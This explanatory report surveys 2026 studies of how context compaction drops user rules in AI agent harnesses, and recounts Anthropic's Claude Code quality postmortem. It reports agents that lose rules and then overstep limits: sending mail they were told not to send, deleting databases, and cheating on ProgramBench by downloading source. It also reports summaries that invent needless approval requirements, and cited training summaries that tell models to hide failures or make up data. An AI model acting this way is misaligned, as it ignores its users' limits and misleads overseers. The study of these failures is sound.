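Losing these constraints affected behaviour less than you would expect from the retention figures. Given two courses of action, the model picked the compliant one in 80 to 86% of cases after compaction, compared with 93 to 98% with the constraint restored. Many of the rules probably describe what a competent programmer would do anyway. The rules most at risk are those that go against the model's usual behaviour, and people often write rules down to change that behaviour.

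### Length, position and repetition

Retention reached about 90% on tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens and fell as sessions grew, perhaps partly because summaries of longer sessions are only slightly longer. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 672 tokens for a 10,000-token session and 857 tokens for a 100,000-token session.

Compacting earlier therefore looks attractive, but it means compacting more often. If a rule had an independent 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it would survive ten in a row about 35% of the time. That is close to the 36% survival rate for gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt after a single compaction at 100,000 tokens. The researchers measured only single compactions, so their results don't show which policy is better over a whole session.

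Later instructions were also more likely to survive. In the tool-use sessions, the same model and prompt kept 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request to summarise, which comes after the session ends. In sessions half as long, retention rose to 59% for the first message and barely changed for the last. Users tend to set out their rules at the start, where they are most likely to be lost.

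Repeating an instruction helped up to about 10 repetitions, and the benefit levelled off by around 30. Emphasis had a limited effect. In the tool-use sessions with gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38%, and adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%. Using both gave 37%, no better than one alone. Across the three sources, rules about process were retained least often and preferences usually most often, but even the strongest of the six main compactors retained only 36% of preferences.

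### Effective retention

A rule can survive in a summary and still have no influence on the model. To measure behaviour, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b the compacted session and then a question with two possible responses, only one of which complied with the instruction. Guessing gets about half of these right, so a raw score of 58% says little. They therefore compared three compliance rates:

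- *B*, the baseline, with the full session and no instruction anywhere
- *C*, with the summary of a session that contained the instruction
- *U*, the upper bound, with the instruction added after the summary, directly before the question

Effective retention is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that remains after compaction:

effective retention = (*C* − *B*) / (*U* − *B*)

In the tool-use sessions with Anthropic's prompt, *B* was 46.1%, *C* was 58.5% and *U* was 98.3%. The instruction could have raised compliance by 52.2 points (*U* − *B*), but after compaction it raised compliance by 12.4 points (*C* − *B*). Effective retention is therefore 12.4 / 52.2, or 23.8%, on a scale where 0% means the summary works no better than never having stated the rule and 100% means it works as well as stating the rule just before the question.

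The formula does not isolate the effect of compaction. With the uncompacted session and the instruction in its first message, gpt-oss-120b complied in 65.1% of cases. Substituting that figure for *C* gives only 36%, so most of the shortfall already existed before anything was summarised. A short summary can also partly make up for context rot, as two smaller models complied more often with the summary than with the uncompacted session. Qwen3-30B-A3B went from 45.7% to 59.8%.

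The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b on six instructions that are easy to check, letting it write its own reply or tool call instead of picking an answer. It complied in 73.4% of cases with the full session and 31.8% after compaction, close to the 27.8% without any instruction. With the rule added at the end, compliance was 99.7%. In one example, the user had told the agent to draft emails and never send them, and after compaction the model called the send tool. These figures leave out responses that GPT-5.4 could not classify, but they suggest that multiple-choice questions understate how much compaction reduces compliance.

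### Carrying rules past the summary

Asking the compactor to preserve every standing instruction helps somewhat. On the chat logs, adding one sentence with this request raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Wang and colleagues had much more success when they stopped relying on the compactor to preserve instructions. After each user message, a second, smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks whether the message contains an instruction that would still apply several turns later, even if the user had moved on to something unrelated. If so, it adds the instruction to a list as one sentence, unless the list already contains it. The compactor never changes this list, which the harness appends after the summary when it compacts the session.

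This method kept between 90.3% and 95.1% of instructions, depending on the source. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. The extractor needs little processing time because it reads only user messages. A 100,000-token chat with about 257 user messages took at most 13 seconds to process, spread over the session.

Compliance improves partly because the list is at the end of the input, where models follow instructions best. The resulting compliance is far higher than gpt-oss-120b achieved with the full session. A harness could probably get some of this benefit by keeping such a list near the end of the input even in sessions it never compacts.

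The extractor's retention was lowest for rules about actions, at 88% on average and 83% on the chat logs, and these are the rules that protect an inbox. It does not cover instructions that reach the model through files such as AGENTS.md. The procedure adds new rules to the list but has no evident step for removing one that the user has withdrawn. Even having every rule on the list does not guarantee that the model will follow them, as the 13 sessions with a repeated rule showed.

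It is uncertain how far these results apply to the strongest models. The researchers tested only one proprietary model as a compactor, GPT-5.4-mini, at a cost of about $800, and considered longer tests on flagship models too expensive. Its results with Pi's prompt suggest that a better model with a suitable prompt can keep nearly everything in some sessions. The study also tests summaries alone, whereas Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back beside the summary and so should lose far fewer of these rules.

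The extractor might not have caught Yue's rule. It is prompted to skip instructions that concern only the current task and to leave out doubtful cases. "Don't action until I tell you to" came in the same sentence as a request about one inbox, so it could count as part of that task. Wang and colleagues report the extractor's results on the three sources with inserted instructions, but not on the mailbox.

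## What summaries drop: controlled experiments

In the mailbox experiment, most deletions followed a summary that omitted the rule, but by then the agent had also reached the point in its task where deleting was the natural next step. Either could explain the deletions. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) separates the two explanations with a benchmark called ConstraintRot, in which an agent gets the same request with and without a compaction beforehand. Each scenario begins with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless work then fills the session, and at the end the user asks for something that would break the rule, such as sending a contract draft to an outside lawyer.

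The final request includes all the data the agent needs, so the agent can't fail just because data is missing. The agent must reply with a single tool call, and a program checks that call's arguments, such as the recipient's address, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. No model broke a rule that was still in its input. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes.

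| Share of episodes with a violation | No rule given | Rule in full view | Rule given, then compacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Without the rule, the models took the action it prohibits in only 47% of episodes, so 47% is a better benchmark for a completely lost rule than 100%. Chen argues that for DeepSeek, compacting a rule can be worse than never giving it, because the summary keeps the pending task and discards the rule. But the difference is 16 episodes against 10 out of 27, and could be due to chance.

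For five of the seven models, Chen also used a language model to judge whether each summary still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. These counts combine ordinary compactions with episodes in which planted text encouraged the summariser to leave the rule out, so they don't measure how often ordinary compaction drops it. Using a simple keyword search to classify summaries from all seven models gave similar violation rates, 1% with the rule and 43% without it.

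### Removing the rule and putting it back

Sessions that produce poor summaries might also lead to poor decisions for other reasons, so Chen took a summary and changed only whether it contained the rule. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of episodes when it was missing and in none when Chen restored it to the same summary.

GLM-5.1 also followed the rule every time in an uncompacted session of 5,900 tokens, and Chen concludes that session length did not cause the failures. But 5,900 tokens is very short for a current agent, so this result is little evidence of whether a model would overlook the rule among 200,000 tokens. The test with the edited summary doesn't depend on this result.

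In Chen's other causal test, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. Each pair of models ran 15 episodes across the five tasks with organisation-specific rules.

| Violations, by summary writer | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek writes | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM writes | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude writes | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's perfect score in the main test therefore reflects its summaries more than its obedience. When GLM worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 8 of 15 episodes. DeepSeek broke it in 14 of 15 with its own summaries and in 2 of 15 with GLM's. Chen concludes that violations depend on which model wrote the summary, not on which model acts on it. The writer does matter more, but the acting model also makes a difference, since Claude broke the rule only a third of the time with the same DeepSeek summaries.

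A developer who assigns summaries to a cheaper model may therefore change how well the main model follows its rules, even though the main model stays the same. A model that follows its rules in one harness may also break them in another. GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 episodes with the summarising component of LangMem, a memory library from the makers of LangChain.

Neither the harness nor the acting model registers a fault in these episodes, because the compaction itself completes normally.

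### Which rules are at risk

Five of the nine tasks involve an organisation's own rules, which a model could not guess, such as a spending limit of $100, a ban on emails in any language but English, or a requirement to deploy only in one region. The other four involve general safety norms against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number or deleting a production database. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the organisation's rules and by 6 points for the safety norms.

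Models learn general norms in training, so they mostly keep to them even when a summary has dropped the rule. Violations still rose by 14 points for deleting a production database and by 10 for reading a private login key. A company's own rule, such as a $100 limit, exists only in the text that the harness supplies. After a compaction that removed all such rules, an agent will probably still refuse to disclose a social security number, so an operator who tests only that refusal won't discover that the company's rules are gone.

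Where a rule is stored also matters. Chen gave three models the same five organisational rules through four channels and then compacted the session. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 points when it was in a memory entry and 33 points when it was in a tool's output. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message, because the harness does not compact that message. Other text that a harness protects in the same way should benefit too, which is why a CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code reloads from disk is safer than an instruction typed into the chat.

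The 30% figure comes from deliberately tight summaries. When Chen lowered the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Most harnesses allow far more than 15 words, so one ordinary compaction is probably less harmful than the main result suggests. But long sessions go through many compactions, and in a test of repeated compaction the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

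Methods that don't write a summary can do worse or better, depending on what they keep. Discarding the oldest messages led to violations in 38% of episodes. Keeping the first message along with the most recent ones led to none, because the rule was in the first message. Keeping the first message would not help with a rule the user added an hour into the session.

### Pinning

Chen's remedy, *constraint pinning*, stores the rules in a protected buffer that the harness never compacts. After each compaction, the harness puts them back word for word and checks that the new input contains them. With pinning, no model broke a rule in the main test. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token session.

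To check whether pinning a rule also makes agents too cautious, Chen tested seven permitted versions of the same actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something under the limit. With the rule pinned, three models completed 99% of them, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the uncompacted history. Pinning a short, explicit rule seems to help models tell which actions it covers.

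The perfect result looks inconsistent with the mailbox experiment, where the agent sometimes deleted mail even after the user had repeated the rule. One likely reason is that ConstraintRot's requests plainly conflict with the rule, while "Keep going" can be read as approval.

The harness also has to recognise a rule before pinning it. Chen's method works only for rules that the harness can extract as a quotable sentence, which excludes preferences that a user conveys only indirectly. Wang and colleagues built an extractor for a similar purpose, and it missed between 5% and 10% of the instructions in their tests.

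### Up to thirty compactions in one coding task

ConstraintRot's sessions are short and artificial. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) studied compaction during hours of real work, with stronger models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran every model in the same open-source harness, OpenCode, so that harness differences could not affect the comparison. One of the four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compacted too rarely to be informative.

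In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks, an agent gets a working program it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The first message sets three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original's source or binary, must not access the internet, and must write an original implementation. OpenCode's compaction replaces that message with a summary, so the rules stay in the model's context only if the summary restates them. The summarising prompt calls for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

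A judge model checked each summary for the three rules. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts. In most disagreements, the judge had counted a rule as present that the researcher considered missing, so the true losses are probably somewhat higher.

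| Summaries on ProgramBench | All three rules missing | At least one missing | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

The loss compounds because the model writes each new summary from the previous summary and the work done since. If the fourth summary leaves out the ban on internet access, the model can't recover it when writing the fifth. The first compaction removed about 31% of the rules. If each later one had removed 31% of those remaining, about 2.9 of the three rules would have been gone after ten compactions, but the measured loss was 1.93. This suggests that a rule that survives one compaction is more likely to survive the next, perhaps because it is now in a short summary instead of a long history.

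The mix of models also makes the rise in the averages look steeper than it would be for any one model. With compaction set to start at 160,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run across the three benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. The later averages therefore come mostly from the models that drop the most rules.

### What real coding sessions lose

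Salle and colleagues studied instructions from real users in SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 44 Claude Code sessions with at least one compaction, a model identified 269 user constraints that still applied at the time of compaction. A judge model then checked whether each one appeared in the next summary.

The summaries had dropped 19% of the constraints, or 24.5% according to a second judge from another company. The losses were very uneven:

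- *Feature requirements*, which describe what to build, made up over a third of all constraints, and the summaries dropped 6.2% of them.
- *Process instructions*, such as pausing for review between phases, describe how to work. The summaries dropped 35.9% of these.
- *Scope exclusions* set limits on what the agent may change. The summaries dropped 36.8% of these.

Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the information it needs to continue the task and drops rules it needs only to continue correctly. Losing these rules matters more because an agent can often recover a lost feature requirement from the project's code, such as when the user asked for a dark mode and the agent has built half of it. But the files contain no trace of an instruction to leave the login page alone, since an untouched file looks the same whether or not anyone protected it.

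### Why task scores hide the loss

The same reasoning explains why developers can test compaction extensively without finding this problem. Most benchmarks set one fixed goal and score the finished product, and the agent can reread its own files after each compaction. When Salle and colleagues moved the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But on one benchmark, PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when it compacted early.

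On the two benchmarks where they could detect violations, the researchers calculated a second score, which is zero for any run in which the agent broke a rule. The ordinary score stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however many times the context was compacted. The rule-aware score was 0.03 below average in runs without compaction, 0.14 below with four to seven compactions and 0.28 below with 32 or more. But runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more time to break a rule, so compaction may not be the cause.

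Saving the complete history to a file before each compaction did not raise task scores either, although the summary gave the file's location. For GPT-5.3-Codex on PaperBench, the score fell further, from 0.38 to about 0.24. Salle and colleagues did not test whether the file helped agents follow the rules, but an agent would have reason to look for a missing rule only if it suspected one was missing.

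Developers also often judge compaction by how much text it removes. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out that even these savings can be smaller than they appear, because the agent may then take extra steps or go back for information that the harness discarded.

### Did the lost rules lead to cheating?

Agents on ProgramBench sometimes cheated, for instance by downloading the original source code. Salle and colleagues warn against blaming the missing rules, because cheating began before the first compaction. A model that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to restate it in its summary, in which case the cheating would cause the loss.

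Their more detailed figures support the point about timing for only one of the three models. Claude Opus 4.6 had broken a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs, usually within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. GPT-5.4 had done so in 1 of 11 violating runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of 10. Most of the latter two models' violations came after a summary that had dropped the relevant rule. But their summaries drop most rules at almost every compaction, so violations would usually follow such a summary even if dropping the rule had no effect.

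Salle and colleagues therefore tracked each rule from one compaction to the next, excluding runs that had broken a rule before their first compaction. When the summary had dropped a rule, agents broke it in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%); when the summary had kept it, they broke it in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Both violation rates were higher for dropped instructions, as expected, but either difference could be due to chance.

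The 0.6% rate is far below the 38% in ConstraintRot mainly because the agents had fewer occasions to break the rule. Every ConstraintRot episode ends with a request to do the forbidden thing, while a coding agent on ProgramBench may work for hours without needing to go online. Half of the constraints that the SWE-chat summaries dropped never became relevant again. Losing a rule therefore usually does no harm, so the loss can go unnoticed for a long time.

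### Why one study finds 81% retention and another 17%

The SWE-chat summaries kept 81% of constraints, while Wang and colleagues measured average retention of 17%. Part of the gap arises because the SWE-chat figure includes feature requirements, which Wang and colleagues would treat as part of the task itself, not as side constraints. Without them, SWE-chat retention falls to about 74%, still far above 17%.

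Wang and colleagues put each instruction in the first message, where losses were greatest, while the SWE-chat users gave their constraints at any point before compaction and could repeat them. Many of the test sessions also combined separate conversations or runs on similar topics, and Wang and colleagues found better retention when the topic changed less.

Which model writes the summary may matter more than any of these factors. On ProgramBench, with the same harness and prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries contained 83% of the rules on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex's contained only 9%. Some of the difference is because Claude Opus 4.6 compacted less often. Most of the compactors Wang and colleagues tested were small open-weight models.

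Neither percentage is a general rate, and a team that wants to know its own rate would have to measure it with its own harness, model and prompt. Instructions about how to work were among the most at risk in both studies, with the lowest retention in Wang and colleagues' tests and nearly the lowest in SWE-chat.

### Shortening the system prompt

Compaction leaves the system message intact, but developers sometimes shorten that message to reduce costs. In *Control Under Compression*, Hou and Yang (2026) tested how this affects an agent. They wrote nine sets of instructions and tool descriptions, averaging about 1,450 tokens, for jobs such as handling refunds or restocking an inventory. They then shortened each set in several ways and had three Qwen models carry out 225 tasks with simulated tools, for 15,525 runs in all.

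With the full instructions, the agents succeeded in 93.8% of runs.

| Success rate, by share of text kept | A model rewrites the text | Keep whole sections | Select individual rules | Cut off the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 80.4% | 55.4% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% | 22.1% |
| 35% | 19.9% | 47.0% | 39.0% | 16.6% |
| 25% | 16.7% | 20.4% | 21.2% | 16.1% |

Removing a quarter of the text did almost no harm when a model rewrote it or when the program dropped whole sections, and it cut costs by 17 to 19%. Cutting off the last quarter, as Codex does with an AGENTS.md that exceeds its limit, lowered the success rate by 38 points. The length of the remaining text is a poor predictor of success. At 35%, the rewritten version and the version that kept whole sections had almost exactly the same number of tokens, but one succeeded more than twice as often.

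Most of these failures would be easy to notice. Of the 9,992 failed runs, 79.7% failed in a tool call and 20.0% because the harness could not parse the model's output. Losing the format for a tool call causes errors straight away, but an agent that has lost a rule against calling the tool still produces a valid call. The simulated tools may also make failures more visible than they would be in practice, because a real email server does not return an error when a message breaks company policy.

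One advantage of the method that selects individual rules is that it calculates, before the agent starts, whether all the mandatory rules and the rules they depend on fit into the space available. At 50% of the original length, agents succeeded in 85.3% of runs when these rules all fitted and in 31.6% when they did not.

### Rules and approvals that nobody gave

Summaries can also add rules. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave small open-weight models record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, each with a ledger that specified which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. After compaction, the agent continued from its own summary, and Chu compared the permissions stated in the summary with those in the ledger.

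In one case, the agent could publish to an internal wiki without approval, but its summary listed as a next step to "request approval to publish the draft on internal-wiki". In another, the agent had asked to publish to a target name that did not exist, and the system had rejected the request. The summary described this as a general need for approval. In a third, a colleague approved a folder rename and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary presented the approval as still valid.

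Few summaries contained invented restrictions or false approvals. On fresh tasks, 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B contained an invented restriction and 0.1% contained a false approval. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. Two instances of Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed each case, but they read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. The human readers who checked a sample also found more cases than Claude did.

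To measure how the false approvals affected behaviour, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and reran it with neutral filler in their place. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu combined these results from two sets of runs after seeing them. In a later set the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. When agents in the first two sets had the full history instead of a summary, they took no unauthorised actions.

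Removing the invented restrictions made less difference. In Chu's preplanned test, the agent still asked for needless confirmation in 119 of 148 runs, compared with 126 before. Most of these restrictions had followed a rejected request, and the agent often still lacked information about which target it was allowed to use. When Chu replaced the invented restriction with the correct permission, including the target, the number fell to 43.

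Pinning would not fully solve this problem, because a correct rule can end up next to a false approval. Chu placed a false approval in clean summaries, and the agent took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. When the true permissions were added at the end of the summary, the agent still took it in 42.

Stronger models can also write instructions for themselves. Chu cites two OpenAI reports on summaries that models produced during training. In one, a model followed restrictions that it had made up before the compaction. In the other, OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. Because both reports cover training runs, they do not show how often released products do the same.

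A small change to the system prompt prevented most of the invented restrictions. Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" with one that limits approval to cases where the written rules or the user explicitly ask for it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents asked for required approvals about as often as before. The new sentence also states a rule of its own, so this result does not show that the old sentence caused the invented restrictions. The rule was accurate in these tasks because every required approval was in writing. In a company where some approvals are required only by custom, the rule could stop an agent from asking when it should, but Chu did not test this.

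## Settings that changed under Claude Code users in spring 2026

Chu changed one vague sentence in a system prompt and measured the effect in controlled runs. In April 2026 Anthropic added two short sentences to Claude Code's system prompt, and customers got worse code for four days. The addition was the last of three changes that spring to make Claude Code worse without producing an error.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem dated 23 April, describes all three. They also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API, through which developers call the models directly.

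| Change | Purpose | Effect | Models | Released | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits | Weaker work for users who kept the default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 4 March | 7 April |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | Cheaper, faster resumption | Claude kept losing its reasoning for the rest of the session | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 26 March | 10 April |
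| Length limits in the system prompt | Shorter answers from Opus 4.7 | Lower coding quality | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 20 April |

Claude Code sends a reasoning effort setting with each request, which influences how long the model thinks before it acts. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. Some users then waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a dialog.

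Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium effort. They may have been content with it or not noticed. In the replies to a Hacker News comment by Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team, one user wrote that they learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day of work.

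The system prompt addition instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic wrote it because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, and released both on 16 April. Claude Code also sent the new limits to older models, which were less wordy. A user whose results got worse that day could easily have blamed the new model and had little reason to suspect the prompt.

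### How a break of an hour removed Claude's reasoning

The second change involves *prompt caching*. The harness resends the session's history with every request, so Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of it. If the next request begins with the same text, the servers can reuse the copy and fully process only what is new. They delete the copy after a period of inactivity, which makes the first request after a long break slow and expensive.

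That history normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, so Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The servers would have to process the whole history again at that point anyway, so a shorter history would save money. The fault worked like this:

1. A user returns after a break of more than an hour and sends a message.
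2. Claude Code sends the history with an instruction to the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning and discard the rest. Up to here, everything follows the design.
3. Claude Code should now drop the instruction, but it attaches it to every later request until the program closes.
4. On each new turn, the API therefore also discards reasoning that Claude has produced since the break.
5. If the user sends a message while Claude is using a tool, that message starts a new turn, and Claude loses even the reasoning behind the work in progress.

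Suppose Claude is fixing a rounding error in invoices. It considers changing a shared library, works out that this would break another team's reports, and edits the invoice code instead. Two turns later the history still contains the edit but not the reason for it, so Claude may propose changing the library. Anthropic writes that users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

The API returned no error because the instruction was valid and the API carried it out. The conversation on the user's screen would also have looked complete. As with clipping at the server, a search of the last request would still have found the missing text. To find the fault, an investigator would have had to notice the instruction and know that it belonged only in the first request after a break.

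Removing old reasoning was meant to save money, but it made the affected sessions more expensive. It changed the beginning of the input, so the servers could not reuse their stored copy and had to process far more text. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints from users that their usage limits were draining too fast.

Anthropic does not say how many users the fault affected. It says that an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays thinking suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so many users who took long breaks probably avoided it.

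### Why reviews, tests and internal use did not reveal the faults

Anthropic had seen the small loss from medium effort in its tests and accepted it in exchange for speed. It misjudged what users would prefer, and a software test could not have corrected that.

The caching change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and automated tests rarely wait that long. Staff were also running an internal experiment with message queues, which made the fault harder to reproduce. Testing the public version did not help much either, because of the display change. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

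Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. With access to the other repositories needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew this code was faulty, and the post does not say how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

Anthropic tested the length limits internally for several weeks and measured no loss in performance. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop this small is easy to miss because two runs of the same system can differ by two or three percentage points by chance on a test with 500 tasks and a success rate around 70%.

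Anthropic began looking into users' complaints in early March, but they were hard to tell apart from the usual mix of feedback because each change reached different users at different times. Suppose one developer on a team has set her effort to high and finishes every session in one sitting, so nothing changes for her until 16 April. Her colleague keeps the default effort and resumes old sessions after lunch. His results get worse on 4 March and perhaps again on 26 March, recover in two steps on 7 and 10 April, and get worse again on 16 April. If they compare notes in late March, she can't reproduce his problem and may suspect his prompts.

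Some users doubted themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes Muratcan Koylan of Sully.ai, who complained that people made you "start questioning the quality of your own work".

### What users measured

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. She opened an issue titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates" in Claude Code's public tracker, on 2 April according to VibeCodeHQ. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

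Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis behind it using session logs from her collaborator Ben Vanik, who posted the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The analysis covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. Its main finding is that Claude used to read a good deal of code before changing any, but gradually stopped doing so.

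| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read | Changes to Claude Code's defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | Adaptive thinking, 9 February |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | Medium effort, 4 March |
| 8 – 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | |

InfoQ (2026) points out that the symptoms resemble those in the postmortem, but notes that Anthropic did not confirm every claim. The timing fits less well, because Claude was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The logs cover only the first week of the caching fault and end before the length limits took effect. They therefore provide some evidence about the effort setting, but most of the decline in them must have another cause.

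Part of it may come from how Vanik worked, since he went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The percentages in the table also work out to only about 1,160 edits in the first period, compared with about 14,900 in the last, so a few unusual tasks could have raised the early figure.

The press also reported how often a script of Vanik's had stopped Claude from ending its work with phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?". The analysis counted 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and none before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to such behaviour, so the earlier zero may partly mean that the script wasn't running yet. The total is also uncertain, because the five categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

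The analysis attributes the decline in February and March to a change that hid Claude's thinking from users. Cherny replied that this change affected only the display, not the thinking itself. He said the more likely causes were *adaptive thinking*, which lets the model decide how long to think and had been the default since 9 February, and medium effort, which he dated to 3 March.

Vanik's data fit the second of these better. Each block of reasoning has a signature whose length closely tracks the length of the reasoning. The analysis uses these signatures to estimate that median thinking fell from about 2,200 characters before 9 February to 720 in late February. It was about 560 in the first days of March and about 600 after 12 March, so the lower effort default had no visible effect on the estimates.

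In a later comment, Cherny gave further reason to suspect adaptive thinking. He had read five transcripts from a user whose requests were all set to high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested temporarily switching adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement, but another got similarly poor results with it off. The postmortem about two weeks later does not mention adaptive thinking, and five transcripts are too few to show how much it contributed.

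Other measurements are harder to assess. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but the only detail Nolan gives of the method is the kinds of defect the team tracked. The security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks with Opus 4.7, compared with 51% with the much older Opus 4.1. That is barely a decline, and it provides little evidence about the harness because the comparison is between models.

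*Reading the Claude Code Hidden Problem Analysis* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) describes traffic that a user recorded between Claude Code and Anthropic's API. The recording covers 17,610 requests from 129 sessions between 1 and 8 April, when the caching fault was live. Such recordings include the settings and instructions that Claude Code attaches to each request, which Vanik could not see in his session files.

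### What Anthropic accepted and what it disputed

Anthropic accepted that the lower default was the wrong trade-off, that the caching change had a bug and that the length limits hurt coding. It reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April. Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were based on real problems in the harness, not in the models.

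Anthropic denied ever degrading its models on purpose. Many users suspected that it was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the problems in Claude Code had the specific technical causes it had documented. Both can be true. Medium effort and the caching change were each meant to cut delays or token use, and a company short of computing power has more reason to do that. But no published evidence shows that a shortage prompted either change.

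The other dispute is about openness. Anthropic's executives first described the changes as improvements to speed and token use that the public changelog had announced. Nolan writes that the company's early communications implied nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. Anthropic has a fair defence on the effort setting, since it showed a dialog and several notices. It could not have announced the caching fault, because it did not know about it. But it had already closed Laurenzo's issue when Cherny reported that adaptive thinking might be at fault. Some users replying to Cherny's comment wanted him to reopen the issue or acknowledge the problem there, while another pointed out that he had received new data since his first reply, about five hours earlier.

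### Settings files that another program overwrote

A user who had saved high effort in Claude Code's settings would probably have avoided the March change, because Cherny says a saved effort level lasts across sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, installing Claude Code creates no settings file, which means many users have never saved a value. They get Anthropic's default, which can change with an update.

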